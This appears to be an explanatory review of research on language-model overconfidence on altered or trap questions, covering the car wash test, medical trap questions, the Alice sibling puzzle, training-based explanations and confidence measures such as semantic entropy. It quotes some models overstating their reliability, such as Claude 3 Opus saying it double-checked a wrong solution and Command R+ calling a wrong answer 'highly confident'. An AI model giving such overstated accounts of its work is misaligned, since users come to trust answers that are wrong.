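Li and colleagues put the car wash question to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers can read the probability of every possible next token. They set the distance at 100 metres and used six phrasings. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they began the reply with "Final:" and read the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. Their score is the difference between the two natural logarithms:

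$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score favours walking. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so $e^s$ gives the odds of "walk" against "drive". If those are the only two words that count, the probability of "walk" is

$$\frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{walk}) + p(\text{drive})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

A score of +2.2 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. A score of +13.8 means odds of nearly a million to one, or a probability of 0.999999. Six of the seven models had average scores between these two values. The table converts each model's average score at 100 metres and gives the shortest tested distance at which the model preferred driving.

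| Model | Average score | Probability of "walk" | Prefers driving from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 0.999999 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 0.999994 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 0.997 | 2 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 0.991 | 200 m |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 0.91 | 3 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 0.90 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 0.08 | 10 m |

The first six models preferred walking in all six phrasings. Their accuracy was zero, so by this measure their overconfidence gap was between 0.90 and almost 1. They did little better on two similar questions, about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three questions, the six models preferred the right answer on 9 of 108 prompts.

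Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For both errands, the preference for walking faded with distance, and the two curves had similar shapes, with a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model. The car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model, so the need for the car did count against walking. In six models, it didn't count enough to outweigh a short distance. GPT-OSS-20B still preferred to walk when the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

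Converting the scores to probabilities hides most of this response. At 10 metres, Qwen3-4B's score for walking was +26.7 for the coffee shop and +12.8 for the car wash. The change of errand cut the odds of "walk" by a factor of about a million, but the probability only fell from almost exactly 1 to 0.999997. A developer who saw only the probability would hardly notice the difference, even though the new errand should have reversed the answer.

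GPT-OSS-120B, the model that avoided the error, had only a weak preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was +0.9, a probability of 0.71, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to give the right answer. Its preference for driving to the car wash still grew with distance, which should have made no difference if it had treated the car as a strict requirement. Li and colleagues conclude that it weighed the same two considerations as the other models and happened to reach the right answer.

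### What the two-word score leaves out

The score leaves out everything a model might write other than "walk" or "drive". If "walk" had a probability of 0.009 and "drive" had 0.001, the score would still be +2.2 and the converted probability 0.90, although the model would almost always write something else. The score may also depend on the added "Final:", since Kim and Kang found that the same answer can get a very different token probability after a different prompt. The researchers also read the score before the models had any chance to reason.

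This last point probably matters, because GPT-OSS-120B did badly on similar questions when it wrote its own answers. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on 500 everyday prompts, including some that, like the car wash question, require an object to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B got 31.7% of that subset right, the second-lowest score of the 14 models. Part of the difference may come from the questions, which are not identical to those in the two-word test. Still, a model's preference before it has written anything is a poor substitute for its confidence in its final answer.

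Models are very overconfident on the car wash question, but it is only one question and was already notorious for fooling models, so the result doesn't show how often overconfidence this large occurs.

### Seven answers to each question

For a broader test, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday choices in which changing one fact reverses the action people prefer. For example, one version involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the other involves a lamp. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. Li and colleagues use these answers to measure accuracy, but the published counts for Claude Opus 4.6 are detailed enough to calculate sample consistency too.

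When the hidden requirement applied, as with the couch, Opus chose correctly all seven times in all 100 scenarios. When it didn't apply, as with the lamp, Opus chose correctly all seven times in 81 scenarios. In the other 19, it answered as if the requirement still applied about 97% of the time. Its average sample consistency on the versions without the requirement was therefore about 0.99 and its accuracy 0.82, an overconfidence gap of about 0.18. There was no gap on the versions with the requirement.

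The two versions differ by only a few words, so this comparison is closer than most. But the errors are the opposite of the car wash error, because Opus applied a requirement that wasn't there. One possible reason is that the car wash question has become familiar, and a model that had learned from it to expect a hidden catch would make this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues warn that the viral question may have raised accuracy where a requirement applies, but did not test whether it caused errors elsewhere. Some of the 19 scenarios may also be debatable, since human raters chose the cautious action in about 10% of their judgements on these versions.

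Other models still made the original error. On the scenarios most like the car wash question, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes.

### Medical questions with a trap

The study that most directly measures confidence on questions meant to trigger a habitual answer is a medical one, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, November 2025). The researchers wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

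They built the traps in three ways, and each question uses at least one:

- **A familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer.** A lethargic patient takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely, so a bleed in the brain seems plausible. But the patient has an invented condition that leaves him without a brain.
- **Too little information to act.** The usual test or treatment looks tempting, but the right choice is to find out more first. An option to seek more information appears in 53 of the questions, though it is not always the right one.
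- **A threshold that doesn't apply.** A man who has lived his whole life on a space station has a normal blood pressure of about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, with a slow pulse and a pressure of 75/59, which would be critically low on Earth.

Kim and colleagues print GPT-4o's replies to two of these examples. For the patient without a brain, the model recommended plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, because his symptoms suggested a possible bleed in the skull. The right answer was to get more of his medical history. For the man on the space station, the model chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of trying to wake him up.

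Each model answered every question 15 times. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly more than any of the models.

Kim and colleagues measured confidence by sample consistency and by an entropy-based version, in which confidence falls as the answers spread over more options. They compared confidence with accuracy on reliability plots, which show how often answers at each confidence level are right. The leading models were overconfident by both measures, and smaller models even more so.

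The way the researchers generated the 15 answers may have raised the measured confidence. Where possible, they set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero. To get some variation, they changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which made no medical difference. These answers could agree more than answers sampled at a higher temperature, although a customer who runs a model at temperature zero would face the same problem.

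The models also answered 254 clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used general benchmark. Their accuracy was much lower on mARC-QA, and their Brier scores were worse. The Brier comparison is weak evidence about overconfidence, because the score also gets worse when questions are harder, even if confidence matches accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and its confidence in every answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its score still rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The reliability plots are better evidence because they compare confidence with accuracy directly.

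It is harder to tell whether familiarity caused the overconfidence. The questions have no matched originals, such as one about the same patient on warfarin but with a brain, so we can't check whether confidence falls when the brain is missing. MMLU-Pro can't serve as the comparison because its questions differ from those in mARC-QA in much more than the trap. A patient without a brain is also bizarre, so a model might go wrong because the case is unfamiliar rather than because part of it is familiar. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert review checked the medical content but did not establish that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. The study is good evidence that models can be overconfident on questions designed this way, but weaker evidence about the cause.

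### Newer models on the same questions

In January 2026 the same group reported much better results from newer reasoning models. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same 100 questions at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 75.1%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians'. There were only five physicians, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 55% to 75%, so the study could easily miss a real difference in either direction. Still, the large deficit of the earlier models had clearly gone.

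In one question, a four-year-old boy with broken legs has no left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. His recorded blood pressure is very low. The older o1 model identified that he had no suitable limb for a standard cuff, then chose to recheck the pressure on his forehead, incorrectly stating that specialised cuffs for this exist. GPT-5.1 rejected this option and correctly chose to start fluids.

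The newer models were generally better calibrated as well as more accurate on these questions. Shidara and colleagues again measured sample consistency over 15 runs and found that it "remains informative for deferral", meaning that disagreement between a model's answers can help show which may be wrong and which questions to pass to a clinician. Agreement between answers gave steadier results than the entropy-based measure. Some overconfidence remained, particularly in smaller models.

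The questions have been public since February 2025, so newer models may have improved because they saw them in training. That exposure could raise both accuracy and sample consistency without making the models better at new questions of the same kind.

### The questions most physicians missed

On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. The physicians' accuracy was 36% on these questions, compared with 73% on the rest. Both studies looked at how models did on this harder subset.

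A model counted as decisively right on a question if at least 11 of its 15 answers were right, decisively wrong if at most four were, and indeterminate otherwise. These cut-offs come from a statistical test of whether the model's underlying chance of a right answer is above or below one half.

| Model | Decisively right | Decisively wrong | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 study) | 45% | 40% | 15% |
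| Claude Opus 4.1 (2026 study) | 55% | 25% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was thus decisively right on 11 of the questions and decisively wrong on five. These numbers are small, so the 95% interval for its 55% is wide, from about 40% to 80%. A model can evidently avoid a mistake that most physicians make. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning did better than Claude on this subset, although it was less accurate overall.

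Both papers call these outcomes "confidently correct" and "confidently incorrect", but a question can get the second label even when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a question has five options and a model picks each of them three times. Only three of its 15 answers are right, so the question counts as "confidently incorrect", yet the sample consistency is 0.2, the lowest possible. A confidence gate would easily catch this. If the model picked one wrong option all 15 times, the label would be the same but the consistency would be 1.0. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these questions where Claude Opus 4.1 repeatedly gave the same wrong answer and rarely the right one.

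Kim and colleagues (2025) also use this subset to argue that the questions are sound. They reason that ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys should make models and people indecisive, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was usually decisive. This is plausible for ambiguous questions but not for wrong keys, because a good model would repeatedly pick the true answer and be scored as decisively wrong. More usefully, they inspected the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed and found no systematic flaws. An outside panel would be a stronger safeguard, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves.

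### Alice's brother

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a short family puzzle and asked them to put their confidence into words. If Alice has four sisters and one brother, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too, but many models answered four. Averaged over several sets of numbers and prompts, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models were below 20%.

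The same models were nearly always right when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has. Alice and her sister have the same brothers, so the model only needs to repeat a number from the text. The harder question looks similar, and the common wrong answer to it comes from using the same method. This resembles the error on altered problems, although the study does not establish that the easier question was common in training data.

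When prompted to express their confidence "as precisely as possible", some models defended wrong answers. Cohere's Command R+ called its wrong solution "clear and unambiguous" and wrote that it was "highly confident". It never solved the main puzzle in the study's tests, so any high confidence in its answers was misplaced. Even without being asked about confidence, Claude 3 Opus sometimes added that it had double-checked a wrong solution and found no mistakes.

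These quotations show that models made overconfident statements, but not how often. Nezhurina and colleagues present them as examples and don't convert them to numbers to compare with accuracy. The statements would help tell right answers from wrong ones only if the models hedged more often when they were wrong, and the examples can't show whether they did.

With four sisters and one brother, even GPT-4o's most common answer over 60 attempts was the wrong one, four, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. The temperature was only 0.1, so the answers could vary little, but the result shows that repeated sampling can favour the wrong answer even when a model sometimes finds the right one.

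Later models did better on the puzzle, but not always on close variants of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the first version of the study, was right every time on three of the four main sets of numbers. It did much worse on a new version in which Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven). Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that its training had included the published puzzle. To test whether this could explain the results, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the puzzle. It too became almost perfect on most sets of numbers but still did poorly on the Alice and Bob version. This is the main reason to test newer models on fresh questions before accepting that they have overcome the traps in mARC-QA.

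### Whether reasoning models reduce the problem

Reasoning models clearly do better on some of these questions, but reasoning is only part of the explanation. In the 2025 medical study, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, scored only two points higher than V3. The larger gains in the 2026 study came from newer models, which differ from the earlier ones in many ways besides their ability to reason at length.

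Results on the family puzzles are also mixed. OpenAI's o1-preview was almost always right on the original puzzle and on a harder one about cousins, while the smaller o1-mini was usually wrong about the cousins. On a puzzle about circles of colleagues, o3-mini's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 10% when a single number changed, and o1-preview also became less reliable. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. In the puzzle experiments of Jang and colleagues, switching reasoning on made two models less accurate.

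More recent models still fail on traps like the car wash question when researchers search for hard cases. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that invite a calculation but rest on something impossible, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5 and 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers revised and selected the requests to make a strong reasoning model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

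Many of the failures came after the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossible premise but went ahead anyway on 44.0% of the requests, and avoided the trap on 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues asked about such cases again without the original task, models could often supply the fact they had failed to act on. Wu and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether a model that notices the problem but goes ahead also reports lower confidence in its plan. If it does, a confidence gate could catch some of these errors.

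## How frequent associations raise confidence in a wrong answer

The most likely explanation for confident errors on altered problems is that the input activates an association that was frequent in the training text, which makes the associated answer more probable, and the changed detail does not lower that probability enough. Li and colleagues' car wash scores fit this account. In six of their seven models, the need for the car weakened the preference for walking but did not reverse it.

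Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly on factual questions. When they deliberately strengthened an association in small models, made-up answers became harder to tell from remembered ones. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

### Why training allows it

A *base model* is a language model that has learned to predict the next token of its training text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models tend to be calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. They measure confidence by sample consistency over 50 answers, counting answers with the same meaning as the same answer.

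Their argument starts from the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For each question, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, its average loss is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

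Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all of these questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them.

The rest of the argument is less secure because it assumes that training leaves no easy improvement unused and that this adjustment is easy. It should be easy when the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes anything. The experiments agree well with the theory, though. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones.

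None of this prevents overconfidence on a rare subgroup. The adjustments in the proof depend only on the model's confidence, so they can't lower the confidence of some answers given at 0.95 without lowering it for all of them. In the earlier example, a model gives the famous answer to 95 real riddles and five altered ones, each with a confidence of 0.95. Lowering that confidence would reduce the loss on the five altered riddles but increase it on the 95 real ones. No other single confidence value would give a lower total loss, so the model stays overconfident on the altered riddles.

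To do better, the model has to tell the two kinds of riddle apart, and training rewards this very little when altered riddles are rare. If five in 100 riddles are altered, the average loss is about 0.199 per riddle, and a model could eliminate all of it by recognising each kind and knowing both answers. If one in 1,000 is altered and the model's confidence is 0.999, it could reduce the loss by at most about 0.008 per riddle, or 25 times less. Many other things the model could learn would reduce its loss more.

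Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that a model can be calibrated on two kinds of question only if it can also easily identify which kind it has been given. Their datasets are easy to tell apart, since a school mathematics problem looks nothing like a trivia question, but an altered riddle looks almost exactly like the original. They also say that their theory allows models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because those questions are not typical of the training text. A test made up of altered problems isn't typical either, so models may be miscalibrated on it for the same reason.

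Most people use models with further training, and these often lose even their average calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was then trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. Many of the other instruction-following models were overconfident too. Step-by-step reasoning also disturbed calibration, but not always in the same direction. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

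Repeating the same data in later training can also raise confidence without making answers more accurate. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The model solved 75.6% of the problems in a standard school-level test after three passes through the data, and 76.4% after ten. Meanwhile, its expected calibration error rose from 0.145 to 0.204, and its confidence in most answers rose above 0.9. Each pass raises the probability of the next token in the reference solution and lowers the probabilities of all others, including those that would begin an equally valid solution.

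Ruan and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability over the whole written solution, so part of the increase may reflect more rigid phrasing rather than more certainty about the final number. They did not test altered problems, but their ten-pass model lost an average of about two points of accuracy on six mathematics sets that differed from its training data.

### Well-known wrong answers

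If frequent associations raise confidence, a model should be more confident in a wrong answer that often appears alongside the subject of the question. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested this with about 26,000 questions asking who directed a film, who performed a song, or which city a basketball player was born in. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Across six models, confidence in wrong answers averaged 0.765.

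The models' training data is not available, so Ni and colleagues estimated familiarity from Wikipedia. They estimated how familiar the name of a person, work or city is from its *popularity*, which is the number of Wikipedia pages, across languages, linked to its entry in the database Wikidata. For the link between a subject and an answer, they used *co-occurrence*, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

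When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answered incorrectly, it often chose an answer that was more familiar than the right one. Depending on the question set, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in roughly 40% to 70% of errors, and co-occurred more often with the subject in 20% to 40%. For example, it might name a film's producer instead of its director. But in errors about film directors, the median popularity was 5 for the wrong answer and 21 for the right one, so many of these errors must have had some other cause.

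Ni and colleagues tested what was associated with confidence by calculating *partial rank correlations* among the wrong answers alone. These measure how closely the ranking of answers by confidence matches their ranking by co-occurrence, controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
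| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.22 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.22 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.23 | 0.24 | not tested |

All 12 correlations for films and songs are positive, as the explanation predicts, but most are modest. Nine are between 0.14 and 0.27, so each accounts for at most about 7% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Only ChatGPT's results, and Llama's on songs, suggest a strong link.

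For basketball, co-occurrence had no clear relation to confidence. Ni and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence varied too little for a relation to show, since a player and a city rarely appear in the same article. In ChatGPT's wrong answers, the player and the city appeared together in a median of one article. ChatGPT also kept naming the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs. Confidence rose slightly with the player's fame, with a correlation of about 0.16 in all three models tested. A familiar subject may therefore raise confidence even when its link to the answer is unfamiliar.

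The correlations between co-occurrence and confidence in Qwen2.5 stayed the same or rose slightly as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. This result covers one family of older models and doesn't measure error rates, so larger models may still make fewer errors.

Co-occurrence predicts errors well enough that Ni and colleagues could use it to correct the models' confidence, but they note that their findings are correlations. Part of the link could come from how they measured confidence. Suppose a model gives the first name "Christopher" a probability of 0.40 and then, with that name written, gives "Nolan" 0.98. The average is 0.69, although the probability of the whole name is only 0.39. The second half of a famous name is easy to predict, so famous answers may get higher averages even when the model gave the first name a low probability.

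### Invented people with informative surnames

An experiment that changes the strength of an association can show whether the association raises confidence in a wrong answer. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. They trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions per person. The models had no other source of information about these people, so the researchers controlled every association.

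They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Each person has the attribute assigned to their surname with probability $\rho$ (rho), which sets the strength of the link. Otherwise, the attribute is chosen at random from all possible values. At $\rho = 0$, the surname carries no information about the attribute. At $\rho = 0.9$, it gives the right attribute slightly more than 90% of the time, because the random choice sometimes matches the assigned attribute too.

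The test resembles an altered problem because it changes one detail of a familiar input. For example, one of the invented people in the training data is Gracie Tessa Howell, born in Camden, New Jersey. Changing "Tessa" to another name creates a person who was never in that data. Wang and colleagues changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training set and asked the models where the original and the new people were born. They checked whether detectors could tell the remembered answers from the made-up ones. Some detectors used token probabilities, while others, including a probe, used the model's internal activity.

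Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was 0, so the changed middle name left a detectable trace. As $\rho$ rose, their AUROC fell, and at 0.9 most did badly. When asked about people who didn't exist, the models also gave the birthplace associated with the surname increasingly often. The same happened when Wang and colleagues gave the invented descriptions to SmolLM2-1.7B, which was already trained on ordinary text. In that test, however, the unknown people were new individuals rather than copies with a changed middle name.

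Because the researchers set $\rho$ themselves, this is good evidence that a strong association causes a model to make up the associated answer and makes that answer harder to tell from a remembered one. It is weaker evidence of overconfidence, which AUROC does not measure. If the person with the new middle name existed and followed the same rule, the surname's city would be right about nine times in ten, so a confidence of 0.9 would be reasonable. The experiment counts every such answer as an error because the person is not real. A real exception to the rule, such as someone born in a different city from the one associated with their surname, would be a closer match to an altered problem.

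Wang and colleagues also trained their models to say "I don't know" about people they had not seen. When the surname link was stronger, the models refused less often on unknown people, and their accuracy on known people fell, almost entirely because they refused questions they should have answered. The models had therefore become worse at distinguishing known people from unknown ones. Models with a billion parameters were no less affected than models with 100 million.

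In a further experiment, the association was between wording and attribute: questions about one attribute usually used the same sentence pattern. Without this link, the models' token probabilities separated remembered from made-up answers almost perfectly, but the separation collapsed as the link grew stronger. The result is relevant to riddles, where much of the familiarity also comes from the wording.

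### The same pattern in larger models

Outside researchers cannot set $\rho$ for a model such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues again estimated associations from Wikipedia. They used SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. They asked the model each question ten times and took its most common answer. Then they calculated the share of articles mentioning things from either the question or the answer that mentioned things from both.

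One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model gave the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right one. Adve's name has hardly any overlap with either. The association with her profession seems to have influenced the answer more than her name, the detail that identified her.

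Stated confidence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and sample consistency both rose with the overlap between question and answer. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that strong associations make models more confidently wrong, but the averages appear to include both right and wrong answers. Right answers also tend to overlap more with their questions, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. A second result avoids part of this problem. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detectors became worse at separating right from wrong answers as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This is still a correlation, and questions with more overlap may differ in other ways.

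### A mathematical model of the failure

Wang and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about *kernel regression*, a simpler method of learning from examples. It predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar inputs in the training data. In their model every label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$f(x) = k(x, X)\,\bigl[k(X, X) + \lambda N I\bigr]^{-1} Y.$$

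$X$ stands for the $N$ training inputs and $Y$ for their labels. The function $k$ measures similarity. $k(x, X)$ lists how similar the new input is to each training input, and $k(X, X)$ compares the training inputs with each other. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that makes the predictions smoother but the fit less exact. The result is a weighted sum of the training labels. Its sign is the predicted label, and its distance from zero serves as confidence.

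Suppose there are two kinds of region. In a *correlation region*, 99% of the labels agree, as when a surname almost determines where a person was born. In a *noisy region*, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a model can only memorise it. With enough data, the prediction in a region approaches that region's average label, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for a correlation region where most labels are +1, and 0 for a noisy region.

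A detector that flags low confidence therefore works on new inputs in a noisy region. But in a correlation region, a new input gets a confidence near 0.98, about as high as if the model had seen it in training, so a detector with any threshold below 0.98 won't flag it.

Memorising the training data does not solve this. A model can fit every training label exactly, including the random ones, and still predict well on new inputs, but the theorem shows that it too is confident throughout the correlation region. The failure disappears if the model treats inputs as similar only when they are almost identical. The model then outputs zero for everything it hasn't seen, which makes detection trivial, but it has learned no general pattern. The associations that cause the errors therefore also help make a model useful on new inputs.

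The theorem applies to idealised, extremely wide neural networks, and nobody has shown that it describes a real chatbot. It also has the same limitation as the surname experiment. A value of 0.98 on a scale from −1 to +1 corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and the predicted label is right exactly 99% of the time in that region, so the model is calibrated there. It is overconfident only on the 1% of inputs that break the pattern, just as the overconfidence in the riddle example was only on the five altered riddles in 100.

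### Recognising a name

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how familiarity affects whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. The model declines by default, but signals inside it that respond to familiar names switch that default off. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but when the researchers artificially added a signal of familiarity, it began to make things up.

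The default refusal can also turn off by mistake without any interference from the researchers. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name probably turned off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar signals in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Some features were active almost only for players, films, songs and cities that the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for those it couldn't.

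When they then strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could even refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Because these are experiments, they show that the features influence whether a model answers, but they do not show how confident it is in the answer.

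In a test that came closer to measuring confidence, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name, and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". "Yes" scored higher even for names unknown to the model, and strengthening the "known" feature widened the gap slightly.

Some examples count against the idea that models overlook small changes. "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" all activated the "unknown" feature, although each is very close to something famous. The surname experiment suggests that such a change may not help when another part of the input strongly predicts the answer. Detectors could use a changed middle name when nothing else predicted the answer, but lost this ability when the surname predicted it strongly.

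Altered riddles also differ from misspelled names. Every word in the Monday riddle is familiar, and so is everything it mentions. Only the way the parts fit together has changed, so checking whether the model recognises each name would not reveal a problem.

### From missing facts to changed puzzles

Altered puzzles differ from factual questions in that they usually contain everything needed to solve them. A model that doesn't know where someone was born can't work it out from the question, so the best response is to admit that it doesn't know. With an altered puzzle, a model that reasons can overcome the association, or it can notice the changed detail and then explain it away, as Qwen3-32B often did with Jang and colleagues' puzzles. Neither the surname experiment nor the kernel theorem covers what happens during such reasoning.

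A direct test would be to train models on data in which a riddle appears 10, 100 or 1,000 times, then measure their confidence in the old answer when the riddle changes. None of the studies above did this. Fascendini and colleagues came closest. They found that models did worse on altered versions of riddles the models could recite, but this was a correlation, and the study did not measure the models' confidence.

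In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) describe a comparable experiment with people. Participants practised arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, repeating some problems many times. Each time a problem appeared, they had less than a second to choose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. Later, some of the practised numbers came back with a different operator, so someone who had often multiplied 23 by 27, for instance, might see the same numbers in a problem where the learned answer was no use.

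The more often participants had seen the numbers together, the more often they chose to recall the answer, even though they had never learned an answer to the new problem. Reder and Ritter concluded that this first feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the parts of the question, not from partly recalling the answer. Because they controlled how often each problem appeared, the result is evidence that repeated exposure causes the feeling, at least in people. But it applies only to a first impression, since participants chose before they answered and could still find that they had no answer to recall.

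## Why sampling, probes and trained confidence can miss these errors

If an association is strong enough, a model will give the associated answer almost every time, even when a changed detail has made it wrong. This is a problem for every source of confidence, because each relies on the same model that favors the wrong answer. Repeated sampling misses these errors almost by definition, since it measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. Token probability and stated confidence usually do poorly too. Probes do best, but mainly when they were trained on similar errors. The studies in this section measured confidence on ordinary questions about facts, mathematics and logic, and none used altered problems, so applying their results to altered problems is an inference.

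### Nine wrong answers out of ten

Suppose a model is given the Monday riddle ten times. It answers nine times that the horse's name is Friday, and once, correctly, that Monday comes three days after Friday. The sample consistency is 0.9, but the accuracy is 0.1.

*Semantic entropy* is a more refined measure of how much the answers vary. It first groups them by meaning, usually with a second language model that puts two answers together if each implies the other. "His horse is Friday" and "Friday is the horse's name" then count as one answer, so differences in wording don't look like doubt. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and the entropy is

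$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

For the ten answers to the riddle, this gives

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33.$$

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ. A value of 0.33 is 14% of that maximum, so the model looks fairly certain.

| Ten answers | Accuracy | Sample consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine right, one wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
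| One right, nine wrong and identical | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Five right, five wrong and identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten wrong and identical | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same entropy because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not which group is right. By this measure, a model that is right half the time also looks less certain than one that is wrong nine times in ten.

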